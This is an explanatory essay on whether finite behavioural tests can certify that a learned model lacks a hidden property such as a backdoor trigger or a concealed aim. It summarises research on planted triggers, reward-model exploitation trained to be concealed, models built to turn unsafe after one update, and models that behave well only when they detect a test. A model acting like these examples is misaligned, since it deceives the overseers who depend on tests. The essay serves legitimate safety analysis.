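# Can behavioural tests certify that a learned model lacks a hidden property?

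## What would it mean to certify that a model lacks a hidden property?

A behavioural test of a machine-learning model gives the model inputs, examines its responses and returns a verdict. In an ordinary program, a person writes each rule. Learned models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, get their behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers (the weights) until the model responds correctly to many examples. Anyone who has the weights can look at them, but they are not readable as rules, so developers depend on behavioural tests to learn how the model behaves.

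Behavioural testing works well for many purposes, such as learning whether a model can translate Dutch. It is harder to show that a model *lacks* something, such as a secret phrase that switches off its refusals or an aim other than the intended one, because a pass then has to support a claim about inputs that nobody tried. Whether it can is a question about inductive inference, the step from a finite number of observations to cases outside them.

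### Models, tests and queries

For this question, a model is a function from inputs to responses. If the same prompt can produce different responses, the function assigns each input a probability distribution over responses. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) set up the problem this way in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. They also make the test purely behavioural by not allowing the tester to retrain the model, modify it or look inside it.

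A query is one input together with the observed response. A behavioural test consists of finitely many queries followed by a verdict. The test is adaptive if the tester chooses each input in light of earlier responses, as people do when they try to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. A benchmark is not adaptive, because its inputs are all fixed beforehand. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives much the same definition, a finite procedure whose outcome depends only on observable behaviour, and includes benchmarks and adversarial test suites. Someone or something must also judge whether each response is bad. Judges make mistakes, but the definitions below assume a perfect judge, which makes the tester's task easier.

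The hypothesis space is the set of models that the tester considers possible before testing starts. It might contain every function from inputs to responses, every neural network of a certain size, or only the networks that a particular training process could produce. Nearly every argument about certification depends on how large this set is.

### What can stay hidden

A hidden property is a property of the model that the responses observed so far do not reveal, whether or not anyone hid it deliberately.

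Misbehaviour on rare inputs is the plainest case. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. On a fraction of the training examples Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front and changed the target, so that the model learned to agree with whatever the user had suggested. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed where it was, at about 88%. With the phrase in front, a working backdoor of this sort makes the model follow the wrong suggestion nearly every time. To find the phrase by testing, Khilar writes, "you would have to guess it". The inputs that contain the phrase are the model's *trigger*: it misbehaves on them and behaves normally on all others. A harmless specimen exists in a larger model, Gaperon-8B, which *Language-Switching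 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines. Its developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pre-training, and the phrase switches the output from English to French. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models process text.)

An aim can also stay hidden because the tested behaviour fits several aims equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. In more tests on such levels, it would have looked like a competent coin collector. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.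 *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was not at fault, since the agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin. Moving the coin still did not settle what the agent's aim was, because an agent heading for the tall wall would have played the same way as one heading right. Evidence favouring "move right" came only from a further series of experiments.

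Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a counterpart in a language model. Reward models are automatic graders that score a chatbot during training. The company's researchers invented 52 weaknesses in them, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that these were real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited weaknesses outside those 47, so the researchers attribute to it a general aim of pleasing the graders. Further training taught it never to admit this aim. A tester who chats with the model sees chocolate in a sushi recipe, but the transcript doesn't show why it is there.

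What a model would do after a further update also matters, because developers often keep training a model that has already passed its tests. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, call a model statically aligned if it produces none of a specified set of undesirable responses, and robustly aligned if this remains true after one step of further training on a given dataset. They deliberately trained models to be statically but not robustly aligned, by rewarding good responses from the current model and bad responses from the model as it would be after one step on 32 harmless examples. On AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful requests, the modified version of Llama-3.2-3B had a safety score of 0.954 before the step and 0.085 after it, while the ordinary version scored 0.975 and 0.973. The drop depended on the training data, since the modified version still scored 0.923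 after a step on mathematics problems. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that standard training commonly produces such models.

The definition of a model as a function fits this case less well than it fits a backdoor, which some prompt would expose. The effect of an update depends on the weights, and two sets of weights can compute the same function before an update and different functions after it. For questions about updates, the hypothesis space therefore has to include weights as well as functions.

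### Lookalikes

Suppose a model without the feared property has answered every query in a test. A *lookalike* is a model in the hypothesis space that has the property but would have given the same answers. If the space contains every function, there will always be lookalikes because, as Wu and colleagues observe, for any finite transcript some other model agrees on all the queried inputs and behaves in any way we choose on the rest. A narrower space may contain fewer lookalikes, or none.

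For random models, "the same way" has to mean "with the same probabilities". Santos-Grueiro calls two hypotheses behaviourally equivalent under a test if they induce the same distribution over everything the tester could observe, and adds that this equivalence need not extend to inputs outside the test. (A model might even arrange it, by recognising tests and behaving well in them.)

The same structure appears outside AI safety. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, use the term "benchmark twins" for two candidates with identical test evidence that call for different decisions. When the decision is whether to certify a model, a lookalike is the twin of a clean model. One of their cases is Tox21, a toxicology dataset, in which they grouped chemical compounds by their results on seven assays. In 97.9% of the groups, compounds with identical results on those seven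 assays had different results on an eighth. In their analysis, evidence settles a decision exactly when no such twins exist. A better way of scoring the same evidence therefore cannot help, because twins get the same score under any formula.

### Soundness and usefulness

A certificate of absence is the verdict "the property is absent" from a test that meets two demands. It must be *sound*: for every model in the hypothesis space that has the property, the probability that the test issues the certificate is at most η, a small number that the tester fixes in advance, say 1%. And it must be *useful*: if a model in the space lacks the property, the test usually issues the certificate, say with probability at least 90%. In symbols, with T for the test and m for a model,

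Pr[T(m) = "absent"] ≤ η for every m that has the property,

Pr[T(m) = "absent"] ≥ 0.9 for every m that lacks it.

The probabilities come from the test's random choice of inputs and any randomness in the responses, not from drawing the model at random. The bound on η has to hold for the worst model in the space. Wu and colleagues likewise require their guarantee to hold for every model in the class.

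Soundness and usefulness are each easy to achieve alone. A test that never certifies any model is perfectly sound (η = 0) but useless. A test that certifies every model is as useful as possible, since every clean model passes, but every backdoored model passes too. Choosing randomly between the two doesn't achieve both. A test that ignores the responses and certifies each model with probability 1% is sound at η = 1%, but a clean model also has only a 1% chance of being certified.

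To meet both demands, a test must approve clean models far more often than bad ones, and it can tell them apart only by their responses. If it certifies a clean model because of certain responses, it also certifies any bad model that gives the same responses. A test that picks its inputs at random can do somewhat better, since a bad model that matches the clean one on one set of queries may not match it on another. Soundness then depends on how often the bad model matches the clean one on the queries drawn.

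Property testing is a related problem in computer science with a weaker requirement. As *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing* (Goldreich) describes it, a tester must accept any function that has a given property and reject any function that is *far* from having it, each with probability at least 2/3. A function is far from having the property if it differs from every function that has it on more than a fraction ε of the inputs. If a function lacks the property but is not far from having it, the tester may accept or reject it. This guarantee doesn't rule out backdoors, because a model that misbehaves on one input in a trillion is very close to a well-behaved model, and a tester with ε = 1% may accept it every time and still meet the definition.

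### Presence is easier to prove than absence

Dijkstra (1970) gave the best-known statement of the asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming*, writing of ordinary software that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". A single input that brings out misbehaviour proves that a model has a trigger, but the claim that it has no trigger covers all inputs, and each passed query checks only one of them.

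Taken literally, "never" is too strong. Goldreich points out that a tester which queries the entire domain makes no errors, at least when the function gives one fixed response to each input. Dijkstra had already shown that such exhaustive testing can be impractical. His university owned a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, which makes 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but Dijkstra argued that correctness on all of them still matters because nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to perform.

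How much a failure proves depends on the hidden property. One bad response proves that a backdoored model misbehaves, but it proves less about a model's aim. An agent that misses the coin may be pursuing something else or may be playing badly, and Langosco and colleagues define the two failures separately for that reason. When the feared property is an ability, such as skill at writing malware, success at the task proves that the model has it, while failure may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. The textbook section *Limitations* gives the example of GPT-4, which at first seemed unable to play Minecraft but could do so once researchers had built suitable software around it.

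### A certificate is more than evidence

A passed test is still evidence that a model lacks the property. Suppose a tester thinks that one model in ten misbehaves on 1% of inputs and that the rest never misbehave. She tries 100 random inputs and finds no failures. A bad model would pass this test about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the probability that hers is bad falls from 10% to about 4%. That is enough for many decisions. But she assumed both the one in ten and the 1%, and the test measured neither. If a bad model misbehaved only in response to one exact phrase, the same hundred passes would barely lower the 10%.

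A certificate requires no estimate of how common bad models are, only a hypothesis space and a bound that holds throughout it. It therefore does not give the probability that the model at hand is clean, which would also require a prior. Suppose a test certifies any bad model with probability at most 1% and any clean model with probability 90%, and is applied to 100,000 models of which only 100 are clean. On average, it certifies about 90 clean models and up to 999 bad ones, so as many as eleven in twelve certificates could be wrong even though the test meets its 1% bound.

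A certificate also applies only within its stated terms. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of systems of AI agents, defines a certificate as a confidence bound together with its assumptions and its scope. The scope includes the model versions, and the certificate lapses when somebody upgrades a model. In the definition used here, most of the assumptions are built into the hypothesis space. If the real model lies outside that space, the bound η does not apply.

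### One string in a trillion

In an artificial example, every input contains exactly one string of 40 binary digits, along with whatever else the user writes. There are 2⁴⁰ such strings, or about 1.1 trillion. The clean model, m₀, behaves well on every input. For each string s, there is also a model mₛ that behaves exactly like m₀ unless the input contains s, in which case it misbehaves in a way that no judge could miss. The string s is the model's trigger, and the hidden property is having a trigger. The hypothesis space consists of m₀ and all the mₛ, a total of 2⁴⁰ + 1 deterministic models.

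Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a similar but simpler family of functions, each of which returns 1 on a single n-bit string and 0 on every other. But they study a different problem, in which the defender has the model's full description and must decide whether one given input is the trigger.

Forty bits is between two and three tokens of text, since the models in Khilar's experiments have vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens and picking one token takes roughly 16 to 17 bits. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, or about 62 bits. The tester's job is easier in this example than in practice in some ways, because she knows what form the trigger takes and will recognise the misbehaviour when she sees it. But it is harder in another way, because a real model that has learned one trigger phrase plausibly responds to near variants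 as well, as Khilar remarks, so more guesses would succeed.

If the tester tries one string and the model behaves well, she has excluded only the model with that string as its trigger. After q different strings with no misbehaviour, m₀ is still possible, and so are 2⁴⁰ − q lookalikes, each with a trigger she has not tried. She can work out by counting how large q must be before she can issue a certificate. From a single bad response, she would learn both that the model has a trigger and which string it is.

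## Which claims about a model can finite data verify, refute or decide?

A tester with enough time could try all 2⁴⁰ strings in the 40-digit example. If a trigger may have any length, there are infinitely many strings to try, and it is less clear that any amount of testing could settle whether the model has a trigger. In formal learning theory, philosophers and computer scientists work out what a given kind of data can establish and how firmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces the field to work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s. Kevin Kelly, Oliver Schulte and others later developed it into a general account of scientific inference.

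### Hypotheses as sets of data streams

The theory treats inquiry as an infinite sequence of observations, which Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, call a data stream. Their example is an ornithologist who examines one swan after another and records a digit for each, depending on whether it is white. A tester can do the same with a deterministic model. She lists all possible inputs, say in order of length, and queries them one by one, writing 0 for an acceptable response and 1 for misbehaviour. Each model then produces exactly one stream. A model that never misbehaves produces 000…, and a model that misbehaves only on the third input produces 001000….

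A hypothesis is the set of streams on which it is true. "The model misbehaves on some input" is the set of all streams that contain a 1, and "the model never misbehaves" is the set that contains only 000…. Finite data correspond to the set of all streams that begin with those data. The data entail a hypothesis if it is true on every stream in that set, and refute it if it is true on none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* treats background knowledge as another set of streams, and the inquirer may ignore any stream outside it. For a tester, that set is another form of the hypothesis space.

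Schulte and Juhl have to assume that any non-white swan eventually turns up in the data, because a black swan might live where nobody looks. The tester doesn't need this assumption, because her list contains every input and any misbehaviour therefore has a definite place in her stream.

### Open and closed sets

A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, some finite part of the data entails it. It is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, some finite part of the data contradicts it, and *decidable* if it is both verifiable and refutable. "The model behaves well on the first hundred inputs" is decidable, because a hundred queries show whether it is true.

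Verifiability, refutability and decidability match standard notions in topology. A set of streams is open if every stream in it has a finite beginning whose continuations all belong to the set. A hypothesis is therefore verifiable exactly when it is open, because that finite beginning is the data that would entail the hypothesis. A set is closed if its complement is open, so a hypothesis is refutable exactly when it is closed, and decidable exactly when it is both open and closed.

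The match is useful because topology has rules for combining sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if each of several hypotheses is verifiable, so is the claim that at least one of them is true, even if there are infinitely many. The claim that *all* of them are true is guaranteed to be verifiable only if there are finitely many. Verifying it means waiting until the data entail every hypothesis, which may never happen if there are infinitely many. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) gives the example that observation can verify that bread nourishes for any finite number of days, but not that it always will. Similarly, "the model never misbehaves" combines infinitely many claims of the form "the model behaves well on input *n*", each of which takes one query to verify.

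### Why "the model never misbehaves" is refutable but not verifiable

The claim is refutable because, if it is false, the stream has a 1 at some position *n*, and the first *n* observations rule out 000….

The claim that a model never misbehaves is not verifiable. Suppose that some method never errs and that, on the stream 000…, it outputs "never misbehaves" after *n* observations. A model that behaves well on the first *n* inputs and misbehaves on input *n* + 1 produces the same first *n* observations, so the method gives the same output for it, which is false. This contradicts the assumption that the method never errs, so no such method exists.

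The second model is a lookalike of the first. Schulte and Juhl find the same reasoning in Sextus Empiricus, who objected in the second century that "some of the particulars omitted in the induction may contradict the universal" and that reviewing every particular is impossible.

Choosing inputs at random does not get around this. Suppose a test makes at most N queries and certifies the clean model with probability 90%. When the test runs on the clean model, each input has some probability of being queried, and these probabilities add up to at most N. Since there are infinitely many inputs, some input has a probability below 1%. A model that differs from the clean one only by misbehaving on that input still gets the certificate at least 89% of the time, so the test is far from sound.

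Both arguments work only if the bad model is in the hypothesis space. If the tester knew beforehand that any model that misbehaves at all does so within the first million inputs, a million good responses would verify that hers never does. Some knowledge of this kind is also necessary, because if *n* good responses entail that the model never misbehaves, every bad model in the space must misbehave somewhere in the first *n* inputs. So for a fixed list of inputs, certainty is possible exactly when there is a deadline by which every bad model in the space would have misbehaved. Schulte and Juhl report a more general result that if only finitely many observations are possible at each step, every decidable hypothesis has a deadline that the inquirer can determine in advance.

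They also describe a weaker standard, which requires a method to be right only in the actual situation and in the one that would have held if the hypothesis had been false. If the model is in fact clean, a method can meet this standard if and only if, for some fixed *t*, the model would have failed by query *t* if it misbehaved at all. The method then doesn't have to rule out far-fetched bad models. But the tester needs some reason to believe that a misbehaving model would have failed by query *t*, and the clean responses aren't one, because she would have seen them whether or not this was true.

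### Reaching the right answer without knowing it

A tester can eventually reach the right answer by saying "absent" until the first failure and "present" from then on. If the model is clean, she is right throughout; otherwise she is wrong until the first failure and right afterwards. Learning theorists call a hypothesis *decidable in the limit* if some rule eventually settles on the right answer in this way on every stream. Here the tester changes her answer at most once.

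The theory gives a reason to prefer this rule. A tester who withholds judgement until she sees a failure never reaches the right answer about a clean model. A tester who starts with "present" must eventually switch to "absent" in case the model is clean, and a later failure would force her to switch back, so she could change her answer twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same argument, with ravens as the example, to defend generalising from a sample.

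After a clean test, "absent" is a sensible conjecture but not a certificate, because nothing signals when the rule has reached the truth. After *n* good responses, the rule returns "absent" for the clean model and for every model whose first failure comes later. For each model that fails later, the probability of error at that point is 1, so no bound η below 1 holds. Convergence also puts no constraint on verdicts in the short run. A tester who says "present" for the first billion queries, whatever she sees, and only then adopts the rule will converge just as surely. Developers need a verdict before they release a model, and a guarantee about the limit does not cover the verdict at any particular time.

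Some claims about a model are worse off still:

| Claim about a deterministic model | Verifiable | Refutable | Decidable in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It behaves well on the first hundred inputs | yes | yes | yes |
| It misbehaves on some input | yes | no | yes |
| It never misbehaves | no | yes | yes |
| It misbehaves on exactly one input | no | no | yes |
| It misbehaves on only finitely many inputs | no | no | no |

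"Exactly one" matters to a tester who has found one bad input and wonders whether there are more. If there are none, she can never be sure of that. The last row adapts Schulte and Juhl's example of whether there are finitely many elementary particles. A model might have one bad reply to one exact prompt, or it might have a trigger phrase that works in front of any question and so affects infinitely many inputs. No rule can always tell these cases apart, because an adversary who controls the responses can supply failures until the rule outputs "infinitely many", then good responses until it outputs "finitely many", then failures again, and so on. The rule either settles on a wrong answer or switches answers forever. In general, a hypothesis is decidable in the limit exactly when it and its negation are each equivalent to the claim that at least one hypothesis is true on some list, possibly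 infinite, of refutable hypotheses.

### Real models have finitely many inputs

The proof above requires an endless list of inputs, but a real language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so its list ends. The proof then fails, because after the last input there is no input *n* + 1 on which a lookalike could misbehave. For a deterministic model, trying every input decides whether it ever misbehaves.

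The objection is correct, so the theorem alone does not show that certifying a real model is impossible. The obstacle is the time needed to test every input, as it was for Dijkstra's multiplying circuit. At a million queries a second, the 40-digit example would take about 13 days. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens, and testing them all at a trillion queries a second would take about 10³⁵ seconds, compared with the universe's age of about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

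If the hypothesis space contains every function, lookalikes remain until the tester has tried the last input. The infinite list is therefore a fair idealisation of a list too long to complete. Because of the objection, though, anyone who says that a real model cannot be certified has to count the queries required instead of appealing to infinity. Those who hope for a certificate can look for restrictions on the hypothesis space that let one query determine the model's behaviour on many inputs.

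Exhaustive testing also assumes that the tester can judge each response by itself. If misbehaviour shows only over a long run of an agent's actions, the tester has to check every possible run, and there are finitely many runs only if their length is limited. If the model's responses are random, trying every prompt once is no longer enough, because one good reply to a prompt doesn't show that the next reply to it will be good.

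### Random responses

With random data, strict refutation mostly disappears. A million tails in a row are logically consistent with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, deal with this by asking for a small chance of error in place of certainty. The possible worlds are now probability distributions, and the data are independent draws from the true one. A hypothesis is *statistically verifiable* if, for every α > 0, there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, such that

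- if the hypothesis is false, each test announces it with probability at most α;
- if the hypothesis is true, the probability of announcing it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

Genin and Kelly prove that the statistically verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets in the weak topology, in which two distributions are close if they give similar probabilities to the events that an observer can check. The theorem assumes independent draws from a single distribution. It also assumes some technical conditions on the space of observations, which hold when each response is simply good or bad. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), which applies the theorem to claims about causes, points out that this notion of verifiability is relatively lax. Learning that a hypothesis is not verifiable is therefore more informative than it would be under a stricter notion.

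Suppose the tester draws prompts at random from a fixed distribution and marks each response good or bad. The only relevant fact about the model is then its failure rate *p*, the probability that a random prompt gets a bad response. If every prompt has some chance of being drawn, *p* = 0 means the model never gives a bad response. Two models are close in the weak topology if their failure rates are close.

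The hypothesis that the failure rate *p* is exactly zero is not an open set, because there are positive rates as close to zero as you like. If a test with *n* queries returns "zero" with probability at least 90% when *p* is zero, it must return "zero" at least 90% of the time when all *n* responses are good, because a model that never fails gives only good responses. A model with a positive failure rate *p* gives *n* good responses with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the test wrongly returns "zero" for it with probability at least 0.9(1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a million queries and a failure rate of one in a billion, that is about 0.899. Tolerating more error would not make the hypothesis verifiable, since Genin and Kelly's theorem rules out statistical verification at every α below 1.

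"The failure rate is below p₀", by contrast, is an open set and therefore verifiable whenever it is true. Genin and Kelly's proof contains a recipe. Adapted to failure rates, it tells the tester to announce "below p₀" after *n* responses if the observed share of failures is at most p₀ − tₙ, where

tₙ = √( ln(π²n²/6α) / 2n ).

If the true rate is p₀ or more, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of a wrong announcement at sample size *n* to 6α/(π²n²). These limits add up to α over all *n*, so the tester can check after every response and still have at most an α chance of ever making a wrong announcement. If the true rate is below p₀, the observed share approaches that rate while tₙ shrinks to zero, so she eventually makes the announcement and sticks to it.

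### Confidence intervals and tests that stop early

Someone might suspect that the trouble with zero comes from Genin and Kelly's demand that the method succeed whenever the hypothesis is true. Dale (2024), in *Confirming the Null*, asks for less, namely that *some* possible data would confirm the hypothesis, whether or not they are likely to turn up. Data confirm a hypothesis, for Dale, if a confidence region (the set of values that remain plausible at a chosen level) lies entirely inside it. Dale assumes that

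- confidence regions are non-empty open sets;
- the possible values form one connected piece;
- every value belongs to some region;
- regions can be small enough to fit inside any open set.

Under these assumptions, data could confirm a hypothesis if and only if it contains a non-empty open set. The hypothesis that the failure rate is exactly zero contains no such set, so data could not confirm it. After a test with no failures, the plausible rates range from zero to some positive bound, and further good responses lower that bound but never bring it to zero. The hypothesis that the rate is at most p₀ contains a non-empty open set, so data could confirm it. However, it is not verifiable in Genin and Kelly's sense, because no method is guaranteed to succeed when the rate is exactly p₀.

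The assumption that regions are open matters, as Dale shows by dropping it. Dale takes one sequence of seven coin tosses whose probability is at most 0.0084, whatever the coin, and rigs the confidence region so that, if that sequence comes up, the region is whatever hypothesis one would like to confirm. The rigged region still meets a 95% standard because the rigging so rarely makes it wrong. But Dale also proves that regions which meet a standard of 1 − α have an empty interior with probability at most α, provided no possible value is isolated from the others. The rigging therefore confirms a point such as "exactly zero" about as rarely as a test that ignores the responses and issues certificates at random.

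If the tester knew that the failure rate was either zero or at least some δ, she could verify that it was zero by verifying that it was below δ. In principle there is such a gap between zero and the next possible rate, because a computer that uses *k* random bits for each response can only produce failure rates on a given prompt that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. As with the finite list of inputs, this makes verification possible in principle, but for large *k* it would take too many tests to be feasible.

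The tester could also be allowed to stop whenever she likes. In *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, Ramdas (2026) establishes when this works, assuming only that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose one class of distributions represents bad models and another represents clean ones. The tester wants a rule that stops with probability 1 for every clean model and with probability at most α for every bad one, so that stopping certifies the model as clean. Ramdas proves that such a rule exists exactly when there is a countable list of events, each about a fixed number of observations, such that every clean distribution gives at least one event a probability strictly above the highest value that event's probability reaches or approaches under the bad distributions.

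When observations come from a countable set, the condition is simply that no clean distribution is a limit of bad ones. No stopping rule can certify a failure rate of zero, because zero is the limit of the rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Written prompts and replies also form a countable set, so the same condition applies to full transcripts. Reading them instead of counting failures doesn't help if the hypothesis space contains bad models that depart from the clean one arbitrarily rarely. A stopping rule can certify a failure rate below p₀, however, because rates of p₀ or more have no limit below p₀.

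That rule may take a very long time if the true rate is just below p₀, and no fixed number of queries is enough for every rate below p₀. Ramdas shows that a common bound on the expected number of queries exists exactly when there is a test with a fixed number of queries whose lowest chance of approving a clean model exceeds its highest chance of approving a bad one. A tester can meet this condition by leaving a margin between the failure rates she rejects and those she approves, which plays the same role as the distance ε in property testing. For example, she might promise to reject models that fail on at least 1% of prompts and approve those that fail on at most 0.1%, but promise nothing about rates in between.

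Even with a margin, these guarantees apply only to the distribution the prompts were drawn from. An adaptive test has no fixed distribution, so the number of failures it finds does not estimate a rate. A model with a trigger can also have a low failure rate. In the 40-digit example, every model has a failure rate below one in a million when strings are drawn uniformly.

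## If no inductive method is best for every hypothesis, what follows for tests?

A tester who cannot try every input has to infer the missing responses from the ones she has seen. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method of inference is at least as good as every other for every possible model. If there were such a method, she could use it without first deciding which models are possible. The theorems do not imply that no test can certify anything.

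### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to find a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short modern version of the argument. An observer sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. Before each digit, a predictor gives the probability that it will be a 1. Putnam made two demands:

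- if a computer program generates the sequence, the predictor's probabilities must eventually converge on the correct digits;
- the predictor must itself be computable.

No predictor can meet both. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it fails to learn. At each step, the next digit is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or either digit if the probabilities are equal. The predictor never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half, so it never converges. But a program that runs the predictor and picks the less likely digit generates this sequence, and could also predict it perfectly.

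The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. If the predictor always expects the last digit to repeat, the construction produces 0, 1, 0, 1, ... Sterkenburg (2016) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam presented the construction to a radio audience as an argument against a "cleverest possible" learning machine.

Carnap was not persuaded. One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws on which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. Narrowing the hypothesis space this way may be reasonable in physics, but it is harder to justify when looking for backdoors. Khilar trained models to answer correctly unless the prompt contains "Quartz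 ledger:", which is also a law that nobody would have taken seriously.

Putnam himself proposed predicting with the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg considers the claim that the method escapes the diagonal argument to be the weak point in Putnam's case. Either way, the method depends on somebody thinking of the true hypothesis, as a search for triggers does.

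Another option is to give up computability. Ray Solomonoff considered a weighted average of all computable probability distributions over sequences, which is not itself computable. If one of these distributions generates the sequence, the average's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. If the loss on each digit is −log₂ of the probability it was given, then on every sequence the average's total loss exceeds that of any computable distribution by at most a constant, −log₂ *w*, where *w* is that distribution's weight in the average.

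This guarantee is strong, but it still allows the event that a tester fears. In the 40-digit example, the hypothesis space is small enough for the average to be computable. If the clean model gets half the weight and the rest is split equally among the 2⁴⁰ models with triggers, each of those has weight 2⁻⁴¹, so the bound is 41 bits. A predictor can stay within that bound and still put the chance of misbehaviour below one in a trillion just before the trigger appears.

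### Better extrapolators but no best one

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) works out how serious this problem is. Belot defines an extrapolator as any rule, computable or not, that takes the digits seen so far and predicts whether the next will be 0 or 1. An extrapolator succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that from some point on it predicts every digit correctly.

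Each extrapolator succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that one could number them first, second, third and so on. Suppose its last mistake on some sequence is at the tenth digit. Every later digit is whatever the extrapolator predicts, so the first ten digits determine the whole sequence. A finite string therefore determines each sequence it succeeds on, and there are only countably many finite strings. Georg Cantor showed that no numbered list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, so the extrapolator fails on uncountably many.

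A good record on a sequence so far doesn't show whether the extrapolator will succeed on the rest of it. After any finite string, the sequence might continue just as the extrapolator predicts, or in any of uncountably many ways that make the extrapolator fail.

Belot also proves that for every extrapolator, there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and at least one more. In a simple version of the proof, an extrapolator *m* fails on some sequence. A new rule predicts that sequence for as long as the data agree with it, and afterwards predicts whatever *m* would. The new rule makes no mistakes on that sequence. Any sequence on which *m* succeeds must differ from it somewhere, and after that point the new rule copies *m*, so it succeeds there too.

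The full result adds an infinite list of sequences at once. Let *l* be a rule that follows the first sequence on the list that fits the data, or uses *m* if it has found none. A third rule starts with *m* and switches between *m* and *l* whenever it makes a mistake. If it made infinitely many mistakes on some sequence, both *m* and *l* would have made infinitely many there. The third rule therefore succeeds wherever either of them does. The same construction improves this rule in turn, so no extrapolator is best.

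Every extrapolator also has an opposite, which Belot calls its "evil twin", that predicts 1 whenever the original predicts 0, and vice versa. If the original is eventually always right about a sequence, the twin is eventually always wrong, so they never succeed on the same one. For example, a rule that expects the future to be like the past has a twin that expects the reverse. Belot finds the two on a par in this bare setting, because the sets of sequences on which they succeed have the same size and topological structure. Adopting a method means making "a bet about what the world is like".

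### Is failure really typical?

A more lenient standard than allowing only finitely many mistakes requires only that the share of mistakes shrink to zero. By that standard, the rule that always predicts 0 succeeds on a sequence of 0s with a 1 at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. It would still succeed if any of those 1s were changed to 0s, so it succeeds on uncountably many sequences. It also fails on uncountably many, and Belot shows that the two sets are equally large, so we can no longer distinguish them by counting their sequences.

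Belot uses a topological notion of size instead. A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if every finite string can be extended to one that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is *meagre* if it is the union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Meagre sets can also be described by a game in which two players take turns adding one or more digits to a growing string. The builder goes first and wants the resulting infinite sequence to be in the set, while the spoiler wants it to be outside. The set is meagre exactly when the spoiler has a strategy that always wins.

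Suppose the set consists of the sequences on which some extrapolator succeeds by the lenient standard. The spoiler can win by doubling the string's length on each turn. When it has *k* digits, she adds *k* more, each the opposite of what the extrapolator predicts, so at least half the predictions up to that point are wrong. She does this on every turn, so the share of mistakes never shrinks to zero, whatever the builder does. Each extrapolator therefore succeeds only on a meagre set, even by the lenient standard. Improvements and evil twins also exist under this standard.

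Most of these sequences are not computable, whereas a deterministic model on a computer produces a computable stream of responses. If both the extrapolator and the sequence have to be computable, successes and failures are both countably infinite. But the evil twin still exists, because a program can flip predictions. The improvement also still exists, provided that one program can generate all the sequences to be added. Belot also shows that success remains rare under a version of "meagre" that requires the spoiler's strategy to be computable. The strategy above is computable whenever the extrapolator is.

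Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes an exception, which goes back to work by Podnieks in 1975. If an extrapolator may sometimes fail to answer, a single machine succeeds by the lenient standard on every computable sequence. After *n* digits, the machine runs roughly the first log₂ *n* computer programs side by side until one of them reproduces the data and supplies a next digit. It never reuses a program that has predicted wrongly, so it makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million digits. It may also give no answer until the right program is among those it runs. No machine succeeds by the strict standard on every computable sequence, and the few wrong predictions that the lenient standard allows could include the one response that a tester cares about.

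Whether failure is typical also depends on how one measures the size of a set of sequences. If a fair coin produces the digits, the share of 1s tends to one half with probability one. But the set of such sequences is meagre, because on every turn the spoiler can add enough 0s to push the share below one third. Belot cites a theorem that every probability distribution over sequences gives probability one to some meagre set.

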